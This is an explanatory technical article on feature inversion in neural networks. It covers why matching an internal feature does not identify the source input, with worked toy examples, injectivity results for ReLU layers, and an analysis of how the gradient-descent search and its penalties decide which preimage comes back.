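# Why matching a neural network's feature does not identify the input that produced it

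## What feature inversion is and which questions it can answer

Feature inversion is a technique for studying what happens inside an artificial neural network. A researcher records the numbers that the network computes at some internal stage for one input, such as a photograph, and then searches for an input that makes the network compute the same numbers. People cannot interpret thousands of internal numbers directly, but they can look at a picture or read a sentence, so an input that reproduces the numbers may help show what they represent. However, many inputs usually produce the same numbers, so the search may return one that looks nothing like the original photograph. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the researcher wanted to know.

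### Networks, features and the usual objective

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a colour photograph. Each unit of the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it, using its own weights. The last layer produces the network's output, which in an image classifier is one score for each kind of object. Feature inversion keeps the weights fixed and varies only the input.

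*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The three units of its first layer compute 4x1 + x2, −2x2 and x2 − x1. For the input (0, 1), the results are 1, −2 and 1. The layer replaces the negative value with zero and outputs (1, 0, 1).

Those three numbers are a feature, meaning all or some of the numbers that a network computes at a chosen layer for one input. The feature map, written f, is the part of the network from the input to the chosen layer. To explain a particular input x_a, called the source input, a researcher uses h = f(x_a) as the target feature that the inversion tries to reproduce. Real features are far longer. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a version of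 CLIP, a widely used image network. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters it as 150,528 numbers, and the feature has 14 × 14 × 768 numbers, also 150,528 in total.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wrote the search in the form that has since become standard:

minimise over x: d(f(x), h) + λ R(x)

The distance d between two features is the sum of squared differences. R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less plausible as an input. They used two penalties for images. One keeps pixel values within their normal range, and the other grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckled noise gets a larger penalty than a smooth patch. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the match. A penalty of this kind is a prior, meaning a preference for some inputs over others that does not come from the target feature.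 The search starts from random noise and changes x step by step until its feature comes close to h. The re-encoding match is how close it comes.

### When many inputs fit one feature

If all we know about two numbers is that x1 + x2 = 3, they could be 1 and 2, 0 and 3, or −5 and 8. Inverting a feature is often the same problem with more unknowns. Any input whose feature equals the target feature is a preimage of it, and the set of all such inputs is the preimage set. A numerical search rarely reaches exact equality, so in practice one accepts every input whose feature is within a chosen tolerance of the target. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same feature. Under an injective map, the preimage set of h = f(x_a) contains only x_a.

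In the toy network, one feature comes from a single input and another comes from many. Only the input (0, 1) produces the feature (1, 0, 1), because it is the only solution to 4x1 + x2 = 1 and x2 − x1 = 1. But the inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.52, 0.12) both produce the feature (2.2, 0, 0), as does every other point on a short line through them. The third total is negative at these points and becomes zero, which leaves one equation for two unknowns. The map is therefore not injective, though a researcher who tried only the first feature might have thought it was.

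The objective does not remove the ambiguity. If λ is zero, every pair with x1 + x2 = 3 gives an objective of zero, and which one the search returns depends on where it started. With the penalty x1² + x2² and λ = 0.1, the minimum is at about (1.43, 1.43) whether the source was (1, 2) or (0, 3), because the objective depends on the source only through its sum. The penalty determines how the total is split between the two numbers, and it also makes the match slightly worse, since they now add up to 2.86 instead of 3.

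### Three questions that share a name

Researchers use "inversion" for work on three different questions, and an answer that succeeds on one can fail badly on another.

Someone may want to know which inputs would produce a given feature. For that purpose, any preimage is as good as the source input, and the test of an answer is its re-encoding match. A single returned image is correct but incomplete, because the full answer is the whole preimage set, or at least a fair sample of it. Work on metamers addresses the same question. In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) applies the term to networks, where a model metamer produces the same activation as a reference image at a chosen layer but differs from it in content. In that work, a large difference from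 the reference is part of what makes a metamer informative.

Another aim of inversion is to recover the original input. *HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) defines inversion as "recovering the natural image that generated a feature vector". Success means closeness to the original, so researchers can measure it only when they know the original. In *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025), a recovered photograph counts as a success if its correlation distance from the original (one minus the correlation of the pixel values) is below 0.1. A recovered text counts if fewer than 30 per cent of its tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, differ from the original. In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (2011), Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez rebuilt recognisable pictures from the numerical summaries that image-search systems store, given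 the position and shape of the regions summarised. They warned that sharing such summaries raises privacy issues.

A reconstruction's closeness to the source image is easy to score, but it doesn't directly measure how much the feature preserves when the inversion method is trained, because the method also uses what it learned from other images. Allakhverdov and colleagues train a second network to turn features back into images and treat the quality of the result as a direct measure of what the feature preserves. Vondrick and colleagues trained their method to produce colour pictures from a descriptor of edge directions, and it often coloured grass and sky correctly but gave man-made objects arbitrary colours. They suggest that grass and sky have characteristic edge patterns. The method may therefore colour grass correctly even if the feature recorded no green.

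The remaining question is what this feature takes from this particular input. If the input is a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the feature consists of a few units that respond to fine texture, a good answer might show the grass and fur but not the dog's outline. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, focuses on this question and denies that similarity to the source input defines a correct answer. A good re-encoding match does not define it either. There is no reference picture to check the result against, so the evidence has to be indirect. The answer should change when the researcher selects other parts of the feature, it should depend on the source input's own path through the network, and it should be blank when the selected feature is all zeros. These tests are weaker than comparison with a known original, and a method can pass all of them and still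 show something misleading.

If f is injective, the first two questions have the same answer, because only the original input gives the feature. But injectivity doesn't answer the question of what the feature takes from the input. A search that returned the whole photograph of the dog would find the correct preimage without showing what the units respond to.

In a real network, how well matching a feature recovers the original input depends on the layer. Shu ran the standard search on 16 photographs, using features from ResNet18, an image classifier, as targets. The resulting images matched the target features with a cosine similarity of 0.958, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Compared pixel by pixel with the source photographs, the same images scored only 0.035. The search nearly reproduced the features but recovered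 almost nothing of what the originals looked like. These figures come from a small sample and a single network, so they should not be taken as general. Onoo and colleagues ran similar searches on 64 photographs and recovered them to within their 0.1 threshold from the lower and middle layers of VGG19, another image classifier, even after adding heavy noise to the target features. For those layers, matching the features more or less determines the photograph.

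A reconstruction can also be close to the original image without matching its feature. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to map features back to images, and it recovered colours and rough contours even from only a classifier's final class probabilities. This kind of training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original on average. When several images share a feature, the best guess is therefore a blend of them, which may not have that feature itself.

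Which inversion method comes closest to the original image depends on how closeness is measured. Vondrick and colleagues compared four methods by measuring how well their results correlated with the original pixels and by asking online workers to name the object in each result from 20 categories. Workers named 28 per cent of the objects correctly with the method that had the highest pixel correlation, 0.671. Direct optimisation, which searches for an image with a matching descriptor, had the lowest correlation, 0.620, but workers named 36 per cent correctly. Someone checking whether a feature preserves an object's identity would therefore choose a different method from someone trying to recover the pixels.

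### Where the method comes from

The idea of inverting a network is about as old as back-propagation, the standard way of training one. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the output error, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, applied the same calculation to the inputs and kept the weights fixed. The demonstration took a small network that turned spelling into sounds and ran it backwards to try to spell words from their pronunciation. Pronunciation doesn't always determine spelling, since "right" and "write" sound the same. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, noted that the inversion for a given target is not unique and depends on the starting point. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks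 Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, described the problem as in general ill-posed, meaning that the data do not fix a single stable solution, because one output corresponds to many inputs.

In image analysis, feature inversion developed around the descriptors that engineers designed by hand before networks learned their own features. These descriptors summarised a patch of an image, often by measuring how strongly its edges ran in each direction. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) was one of the most popular for detecting objects. Vondrick and colleagues wanted to know why a detector built on HOG had found a car in a patch of sea water. They inverted the patch's descriptor and the resulting picture looked like a car, so they blamed the descriptor and expected little help from a better learning algorithm or more data. They noted that HOG maps many images to the same descriptor and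 so has no exact inverse. They wrote the matching objective without a penalty, and got poor results when they tried to minimise it by gradient descent.

Mahendran and Vedaldi added the penalty and applied one procedure both to hand-made descriptors and to the layers of a deep network. They expected more than one answer, because a common hypothesis held that networks collapse irrelevant differences between images, such as lighting and viewpoint, which would mean that no unique inverse exists. They therefore ran the search from several random starting points and treated the variation among the results as the finding. One example shows five reconstructions of a single photograph from the 1,000 numbers near the end of an image classifier. The images differ visibly, but their representations in the network are practically equivalent, so the 1,000 numbers do not determine whatever varies among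 them. The extended version, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), describes the object of study as the class of all images that share one representation, and uses it to characterise the information that the network has lost.

On this account a returned image is a sample from the preimage set. Shu objects to reading a single such image as a picture of what the network saw in the photograph. Many inputs can match the target feature, so matching it does not specify the inverse that belongs to the source input. Which candidate the search returns depends on the starting point, the penalty and the course of the search, none of which has anything to do with the source input. Shu's query contains the network, the source input, the layer and the selected part of the feature, whereas the standard search receives only the network and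 the target numbers. The result is a source-tied inverse, computed from the target feature and further information about the source input, in this case the network's local derivatives there.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) wanted to learn what information a feature's values preserve, so their search used only those values and a generic image prior. It left out other information from the source input, such as the intermediate-layer activations that DeConvNet, an earlier visualisation technique, reuses. Any detail in the result that the prior could not have supplied must therefore come from the feature. A source-tied inverse loses this guarantee because it also uses information from the source input to connect the result to that input. A close resemblance between the two may then be weak evidence of what the feature preserves.

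## Working out what a feature map discards

The network's design and weights determine which changes to an input leave its feature exactly the same. A researcher can find many of these changes before running an inversion search by examining the operations between the input and the chosen layer. As Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, inputs that agree at one layer agree at every later layer, because each layer computes only from the numbers it receives. Some networks, including the ResNet classifiers discussed below, add a layer's input to its output. In these networks, information that an operation drops may still pass around it, so the rule applies only to the sum.

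### Operations that merge inputs

Most layers begin by computing weighted sums Wx, where x is the input and each row of W holds one unit's weights. If a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx, so adding v to any input leaves the output unchanged. All such v form the layer's null space. For a single unit that computes x1 + x2, the null space contains every change that raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount. The dimension of the null space, which is the number of independent directions in it, equals the number of inputs minus the rank of W, which is the number of independent rows. The rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so a layer with fewer outputs than inputs always has a nonzero null space.

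Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured the null space of the first layer in several vision transformers, which are image networks that cut a picture into square patches and apply the same weights to each patch. One of them, ViT-base, turns each patch into 768 numbers. In the version with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each patch has 3,072 input numbers, and the null space has 2,304 dimensions. Because this holds for every patch, three quarters of the directions in which a picture can vary have no effect on anything the network computes. The version with patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 input numbers per patch, and its null space has only 2 dimensions. When Liu and colleagues added noise made from null-space vectors to a photograph, the model's predictions stayed the same.

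The size of a null space as small as 2 dimensions is hard to measure exactly. Ozbulak and colleagues count 13 dimensions for a ViT-Base, perhaps because they used different trained weights or a different tolerance. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, note that even slight random noise gives almost any matrix full rank, so in practice one counts only the directions in which the output changes by more than a chosen threshold. Image files also store whole numbers, and rounding a null-space change to fit usually leaves the feature nearly, but not exactly, the same.

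Convolutional layers need more care because they apply the same weights to small, overlapping patches. The first layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, applies 64 sets of weights to patches of 7 by 7 color pixels, or 147 numbers, and Ozbulak and colleagues give its null space 84 dimensions. That is correct for one patch. But most pixels belong to several patches, and a change to the input leaves the layer's output unchanged only if it has no effect in any patch it touches. The null space of the whole layer may be much smaller than the figure for one patch suggests.

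After the weighted sums, many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Totals of −2 and −7 both become 0, so any change that keeps a negative total at or below zero leaves that output unchanged. Adding a null-space vector of any size to any input leaves the weighted sums unchanged, but ReLU hides a change only while the total stays at or below zero. Some other functions used in place of ReLU keep different totals distinct. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative totals by a small positive number, and tanh maps every total to a different value between −1 and 1. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) observe in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that with such functions a layer is injective whenever its weighted sums are. They add that inverting a leaky ReLU layer may be unstable when the small multiplier is close to zero, since tiny errors in the feature then become large errors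 in the input.

Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window. The output stays the same if the other numbers change to any value up to the largest, or if the largest moves to another position in the window. A window holding 1, 5, 2 and 0 gives 5, as does one holding 5, 4, −3 and 4.

Average pooling is linear, so its null space consists of the changes that add up to zero within each window. Near its end, ResNet-50 computes 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at 49 places in the picture. The network then averages each grid to a single number, which reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048 and discards where in the picture each pattern was.

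Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a convenient range, and some kinds give different inputs the same output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers it receives and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (10, 20, 30) all into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), because adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by a positive one, does not change the result (apart from a tiny effect of the constant that prevents division by zero). Batch normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from a whole batch of training examples. After training it usually uses stored averages, which do not depend on the input, and Puthawala and colleagues show that it is then one-to-one. They find that layer normalisation and the related instance and group normalisation are not.

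### The preimage set of a two-unit network

In a very small network it is possible to write down everything that the feature map discards. Take three inputs and two units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x3)

For the source input (2, 1, 3), the totals are 3 and −2, and the target feature is therefore (3, 0).

We can find the preimages by considering each unit in turn. The first unit is active, meaning its total is positive, so its output equals its total. Every preimage must therefore satisfy x1 + x2 = 3. The second unit is inactive. Its output of 0 tells us only that its total, x2 − x3, was not positive, so x3 ≥ x2. The preimage set consists of all inputs with x1 + x2 = 3 and x3 ≥ x2.

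The equation restricts the three-dimensional space of inputs to a plane, and the inequality keeps half of that plane, which is still two-dimensional. The inputs (0, 3, 3), (1.5, 1.5, 100) and (−5, 8, 20) all lie in that half and produce (3, 0) exactly. Limiting the inputs to a range, as with pixel values, bounds the set but still leaves infinitely many members. If each input must lie between 0 and 4, the preimage set is a quadrilateral with corners at (3, 0, 0), (3, 0, 4), (0, 3, 3) and (0, 3, 4), and any weighted average of the corners is also a preimage.

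The same network discards more at some inputs than at others. The input (2, 4, 1) activates both units and gives the feature (6, 3), so the preimages satisfy two equations and form a line. The input (−2, 1, 3) activates neither unit and gives (0, 0), so the preimages only have to satisfy two inequalities and form a solid three-dimensional region.

Similar reasoning works for deep networks built from weighted sums and ReLU. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes an algorithm that computes preimages backwards through such a network, and finds that even a single output generally has a preimage set of several flat-faced regions, which extend without limit if the inputs are unbounded. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that an output of a ReLU layer can have no preimage, one preimage or a whole region of them. In the previous section's network, whose two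 inputs lie between 0 and 1, no input gives (0, 0, 1), because the first unit is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then the third unit is 0 too. A researcher who edits a target feature by hand may therefore create one that no input can produce.

### Counting directions and bits

Nobody can list the preimages this way for a large network, but we can count the directions the feature map must discard. We do this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small input change on each feature number. In the small network at (2, 1, 3), its rows are (1, 1, 0) for the active unit and (0, 0, 0) for the inactive one. Its rank is 1, so 3 − 1 = 2 independent directions leave the feature the same to first order. One such pair is (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which span the plane found above. The Jacobian does not show how far the input can move in these directions before the feature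 changes. From the source input, x3 can increase without limit, but if it falls below 1, the value of x2, the second unit switches on.

A Jacobian's rank cannot exceed its number of outputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-50's average-pooled feature has 2,048. At a typical input, therefore, at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 independent directions leave the feature unchanged to first order. The trained ResNet-50 is linear as long as the same units stay active and the same positions win the max pooling, so small enough moves in these directions leave the feature exactly the same, apart from rounding. Vision transformers also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so for them this is only approximately true. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, describe the null space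 of CLIP's Jacobian in these terms.

Feng and colleagues show that the rank of the Jacobian cannot increase with depth. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of several layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and the rank of a product is never greater than that of any of its factors. One narrow layer therefore limits the rank at every later layer, however wide those layers are. Computing the full Jacobian of part of ResNet-50 for one input takes more than 150 gigabytes of memory and several days. They therefore measured the effect of only the central 16 by 16 pixels, and found that the rank fell with depth in convolutional networks, transformers and a third family of image networks.

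The 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 feature are also far from independent. Feng and colleagues found that keeping only the 131 directions in which the feature varied most across images was enough to preserve 95 per cent of the classifier's accuracy. The other 1,917 directions may still carry details of the picture that the classifier hardly uses but an inversion could recover.

These arguments treat inputs and features as continuous quantities, but a computer stores both with limited precision. An image with 8 bits per number takes up 150,528 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. The pooled feature, at the usual 32 bits per number, takes up 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 bits. There are 2^1,204,224 possible images and at most 2^65,536 possible features, so some images must have exactly the same feature, and on average at least 2^1,138,688 images share each one. This holds whatever the network's weights are, and for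 any other function with inputs and outputs of these sizes. At most 2^65,536 images, a tiny fraction of the total, can have a feature to themselves. However, nearly all the images in this count look like random static, so the argument doesn't show that any two photographs share a feature.

When a feature has more numbers than the input, comparing the two counts is not enough to tell whether different images produce the same feature. The first layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, turns the image's 150,528 numbers into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816. The max pooling that follows reduces these to 200,704, still more than the image has. The total drops to 100,352 in the second of the network's four main stages, and from there on some different images must produce the same feature, whatever the weights. Before that point, whether any do depends on the weights.

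### When a ReLU layer merges no inputs

In a single ReLU layer, each active unit gives an equation that every preimage must satisfy. If the active units give as many independent equations as the layer has inputs, the source input is the only preimage. This is why, in the previous section's network with two inputs, (1, 0, 1), which has two active units, had a single preimage, while (2.2, 0, 0), which has one, had a line of them.

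Puthawala and colleagues proved that a layer without bias (a constant that a unit adds to its total) is injective exactly when, for every input, the units whose totals are zero or more supply a full set of independent equations. A layer with n inputs therefore needs at least 2n outputs. The units active for an input x are inactive for −x, so for almost any x, the layer needs n units for x and a different n for −x.

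With the right weights, 2n outputs are also enough. One unit can compute max(0, x1) and another max(0, −x1), and subtracting the second from the first gives x1. Three inputs take six units, and the source input (2, 1, 3) becomes (2, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0). The small network above has only two units, so no choice of weights could make it injective. Adding biases does not lower the minimum below 2n. A unit with a negative bias is inactive for all inputs close to zero, and Puthawala and colleagues show that one can ignore such units when testing for injectivity.

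A layer with random weights needs many more outputs to be injective. On average, half of its units are active, so slightly more than 2n outputs will usually identify one particular input. Puthawala and colleagues cite earlier work that shows this for 2.1 outputs per input dimension. But injectivity must hold for every input, including one chosen after seeing the weights. At the same ratio, they found that an input pointing opposite to the average direction of the units' weights left fewer than n units active. They then mixed this input with images of handwritten digits and tried to recover the mixtures from noisy features, with poorer results where too few units were active.

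For several years, it was not known how many outputs a random layer needs to be injective. Puthawala and colleagues proved that, as layers with normally distributed random weights and no bias grow large, the probability of injectivity goes to 1 if there are at least 10.5 outputs per input dimension and to 0 if there are at most 3.3. Other researchers then conjectured that the threshold is about 8.34. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues refuted that conjecture in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023). They restated the problem as finding the input direction with the fewest active units, which physicists had already studied in another form, and used the physicists' methods to derive a formula that predicts a lower threshold. Xie proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (2026) that there is a single sharp threshold, given by this formula, and that it lies between 4 and 7.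 Its numerically calculated value is about 6.698. At that width, about 3.3n units are active for a typical n-dimensional input, but only about n are active for the input that activates the fewest.

The first layer of ResNet-18 has about 5.3 outputs per input, more than the minimum of 2 but less than the 6.7 that a random layer needs. This comparison is only a rough guide, because trained weights are not independent and random, and a convolution reuses the same weights across the picture. Inverting one photograph also depends less on the worst case than on that photograph. If about half of the layer's units are active, they give about 400,000 equations for 150,528 unknowns, and the photograph may well be the only preimage, provided that enough of the equations are independent.

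An image network also doesn't need to be injective over all possible inputs, since pixel values lie within fixed limits. A layer that computes max(0, x) for each input maps every negative number to 0, but it loses nothing if its inputs are never negative. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) derives conditions for a layer with biases to be injective on a bounded set of inputs, gives algorithms that estimate how large the biases can be before injectivity fails, and provides formulas for recovering the input when the layer is injective.

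### What the colliding inputs look like

Counting dimensions cannot show whether the other preimages look any different from the source input. The 148,480 directions in ResNet-50 might all add speckle too faint to notice, in which case a search would return something close to the original photograph, or they might turn the photograph into a different scene. Finding out requires examining the preimages.

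*SING* (2026) offers a way to find what the last layer of a classifier discards. In most classifiers, this layer computes class scores as weighted sums of the feature's values. It has a null space, which consists of the directions in which the feature can change without affecting the scores. The method removes the feature's null-space part and compares the result with the original in a space shared by images and text. A large gap means that the removed part holds content people would recognise, such as colours, textures or backgrounds.

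Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, looked for regions of input images that all have the same feature. They start from the rule for the two-unit network, where each active unit gives an equation and each inactive unit gives an inequality. If a layer has d inputs and N₊ active units, and N₊ is smaller than d, the inputs that satisfy all these conditions form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces that contains every weighted average of its points. The polytope generally has at least d − N₊ dimensions. Because the polytopes result from ReLU itself, they argue that training on more data may change their size but will not in general remove them.

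To find the corners, they picked a unit that was inactive for the target and searched for an image that made that unit's total as negative as possible, while keeping the active units at their target values and the other inactive units' totals close to zero. Picking a different inactive unit led to a different corner. For a layer deep in the network, the polytope lies in the space of the previous layer's outputs, and not every point in that space comes from an image, so they searched over the pixels directly. The results match the target only approximately, as the paper's title indicates.

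Their first experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. The target was the first-layer feature of an image of a 7. They found five corners by starting the search from that image and five more by starting from a different digit. For each set, they generated 2,000 random weighted averages of the corners. The network classified every average as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0, even though the corners in the second set were clearly not 7s. Within each set, the corners were about an eighth as far apart as two typical images from the dataset.

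They repeated the experiment on the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a classifier of photographs, and again every average they tested received the target's label. But the corners of a single polytope were hard to tell apart by eye, because they differed mainly in fine detail, to which people are not very sensitive. One could therefore object that such collisions matter little.

To meet that objection, Li and colleagues restricted the search to images assembled from patches of real photographs, which forces the differences into coarser, more visible parts of the picture. They ran the search twice from the same photograph of a church. When the target was the church's own feature, the corners now differed in ways that people could see. When the target was the feature of a cleaver, the network labelled all 2,000 averages of the corners a cleaver, although the corners did not resemble one.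 It gave that label an average probability of 0.80, against 0.999 for the real cleaver, so the features were close but not equal.

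## Searching for a matching input and what decides which one comes back

Researchers usually look for a preimage by gradient descent on the input. The search's starting point, its penalties and how long it runs determine which of the many matching inputs it returns.

### The search as an algorithm

The researcher computes the target feature h = f(x_a) once from the source input x_a, and the search does not use x_a again.

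1. Fill the candidate x with random noise.
2. Run the network up to the chosen layer to get f(x).
3. Compute the mismatch, which is the sum of squared differences between f(x) and h.
4. Compute the gradient of the mismatch by back-propagation. For each input number, it gives the effect of a small change on the mismatch.
5. Move every input number a small step in the direction that lowers the mismatch.
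6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

With a step size η and the Jacobian J(x), the fifth step is

x ← x − 2η J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − h)

Shu points out that these derivatives come from the candidate as it changes. The search never uses the network's derivatives at the source input.

The mismatch is the same at every preimage, so minimising it does not favour the source input. In the two-unit network, a search that starts from the same noise takes the same steps whether the source was (2, 1, 3) or (0, 3, 3), so it can recover at most one of them.

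A penalty λR(x) can make the source input score worse than another input. Every preimage of the feature has zero mismatch, so any preimage with a smaller penalty than the source scores better. For example, if the penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, a smoothed photograph with the same feature scores better than the original.

### Where the search ends for a linear map

For a linear map f(x) = Ax, we can work out the end point exactly. The gradient of the squared mismatch is 2Aᵀ(Ax − h), so each step is

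x_{t+1} = x_t − 2η Aᵀ(A x_t − h)

Multiplying Aᵀ by any list of numbers gives a weighted sum of the rows of A. The search's total movement from the starting point x0 is therefore a weighted sum of rows too, however many steps it takes. The null space is perpendicular to every row, so the search never moves along it.

The mismatch r_t = A x_t − h shrinks to zero if η is small enough. Multiplying the update by A and subtracting h gives r_{t+1} = (I − 2ηAAᵀ) r_t. The singular values σ of A measure how strongly the map responds to different directions of the input, and each step multiplies the part of r_t that belongs to σ by 1 − 2ησ². If η is positive and smaller than 1/σ_max², where σ_max is the largest singular value, this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every nonzero σ, so those parts of r_t shrink to zero. There are no other parts, because the source input produces h.

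The search therefore ends at x0 plus a weighted sum of rows u that satisfies Au = h − A x0. Only one such u exists, since two of them would differ by a vector that is both a sum of rows and in the null space, and only zero is both. The pseudoinverse A⁺ gives exactly this solution, so

x_end = x0 + A⁺(h − A x0)

Putting h = A x_a into the formula shows where each part of the result comes from:

x_end = A⁺A x_a + (I − A⁺A) x0

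The matrix A⁺A keeps the part of an input that affects the feature, and I − A⁺A keeps the part that does not. The input that the search returns takes the first part from the source input and the second from the starting noise. Of all matching inputs, it is the closest to the starting noise.

At least 148,480 of the 150,528 input directions leave ResNet-50's average-pooled feature unchanged to first order. If the network were linear, the search would match the feature perfectly while leaving the starting noise unchanged in those directions, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total.

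### Running it on the two-unit network

The two-unit network computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x3). The source input is (2, 1, 3), and the target is (3, 0). If the search starts from (1, 0, 5), the totals are 1 and −5, so the feature is (1, 0) and the mismatch is 4. Only the first unit is active, and the gradient is (−4, −4, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the candidate becomes (1.4, 0.4, 5), its feature becomes (1.8, 0) and the mismatch falls to 1.44. Each further step closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, and the candidate approaches (2, 1, 5).

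The formula gives the same answer. The active row is (1, 1, 0). Multiplying its pseudoinverse by the gap of 2 gives (1, 1, 0), and adding this to the starting input gives (2, 1, 5). The table shows the results from other starting points, and the exact match with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared inputs).

| Search | Input returned | Its feature |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from (1, 0, 5) | (2, 1, 5) | (3, 0) |
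| Descent from (0, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 5) | (3, 0) |
| Descent from (1, 0, −2) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Descent from (−2, 1, 3) | (−2, 1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Exact match with the smallest norm | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 0) |

The first two runs match the target exactly, but neither returns the source. The 5 in both results comes from the starting point. The feature fixes the sum of the first two inputs, and the difference between them also comes from the starting point. The first run gets 2 and 1 right only because its starting point happened to have the same difference as the source.

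At the start (1, 0, −2), both units are active, so the search must also lower the second total from 2 to 0, and it ends on the edge of the preimage set. At the start (−2, 1, 3), neither unit is active, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves, although the mismatch is 9. Because a search can fail to find any match, a researcher should check how closely the result's re-encoding matches the target feature before interpreting the result.

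The smallest-norm answer no longer depends on the starting point. A match needs x1 + x2 = 3 and x3 ≥ x2, so the norm is smallest when x3 = x2. Minimising x1² + 2x2² then gives x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The squared norm of (2, 1, 1) is 6, against 14 for the source, so a rule that favours small norms does not return the source. The rule would also return (2, 1, 1) if the source had been (0, 3, 3).

In practice, the search usually adds the norm to the mismatch as a penalty, so the input it returns need not match the target feature exactly. With a weight of 0.1 on the squared norm, the minimum is at about (1.85, 0.97, 0.88), which has the feature (2.82, 0.09).

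### What each setting does

The search should start from random noise because, by the end-point formula, the result keeps whatever the feature map ignores in the starting image. If the search started from the source photograph, the mismatch would already be zero and the photograph would come back unchanged, which would look like perfect recovery. Starting from a blurred copy causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

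A penalty has the most influence over the parts of the input that the feature does not constrain. For a linear map and a penalty of λ times the squared norm, the best input keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the source's component along a direction with singular value σ. With λ = 0.1, that is 91 per cent for σ = 1, 9 per cent for σ = 0.1, and nothing for a direction that the map sends to zero. The penalty also makes the inversion more stable. Without it, inversion multiplies an error in the feature by 1/σ, which is 100 for σ = 0.01. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) concludes that stable inversion needs regularisation, of which such penalties are the usual form.

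Mahendran and Vedaldi used a norm penalty with a sixth power instead of the square. A pixel twice as far from the mean adds 64 times as much to the penalty, so the penalty hardly affects ordinary values but discourages extreme ones. In 2016 they added a hard limit on pixel values, and found that without the softer penalty many pixels ended up at the limit.

Total variation, the other common penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the reconstruction depends on whether it uses the differences themselves or their squares. A row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 6 and a row with the values 0, 2, 4, 6 both have differences that add up to 6, so the plain version penalises a sudden jump and a gradual slope equally. The squares add up to 36 for the jump and 12 for the slope, so the squared version penalises the jump more. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain version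 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions at the positions that the network samples. The squared version removed the spikes but also blurred real edges.

Jitter shifts the candidate by a few random pixels at each step before comparing its feature with the same target. The search therefore lowers the average mismatch over many shifts, which disfavours inputs that match only at one exact position. Even the source photograph usually has some mismatch under jitter, because shifting it changes its feature. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter in 2016 to counteract the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers, and found that it generally gave crisper images.

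The number of steps matters because some directions converge very slowly. Suppose the largest singular value is 1 and the step size is 0.5. Along a direction with σ = 0.01, the gap between the current input and the source shrinks by a ten-thousandth at each step. After 2,000 steps 82 per cent of the gap remains, and after 10,000 steps 37 per cent. The map responds weakly to this direction, so the gap adds little to the mismatch. The match can therefore look nearly perfect while the input is still far from the source.

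A weak penalty also acts slowly. In the two-unit network, with a penalty weight of 0.001, a step size of 0.1 and a starting point of (1, 0, 5), the third input falls only from 5 to about 3.35 in 2,000 steps, though it would eventually get close to 1.

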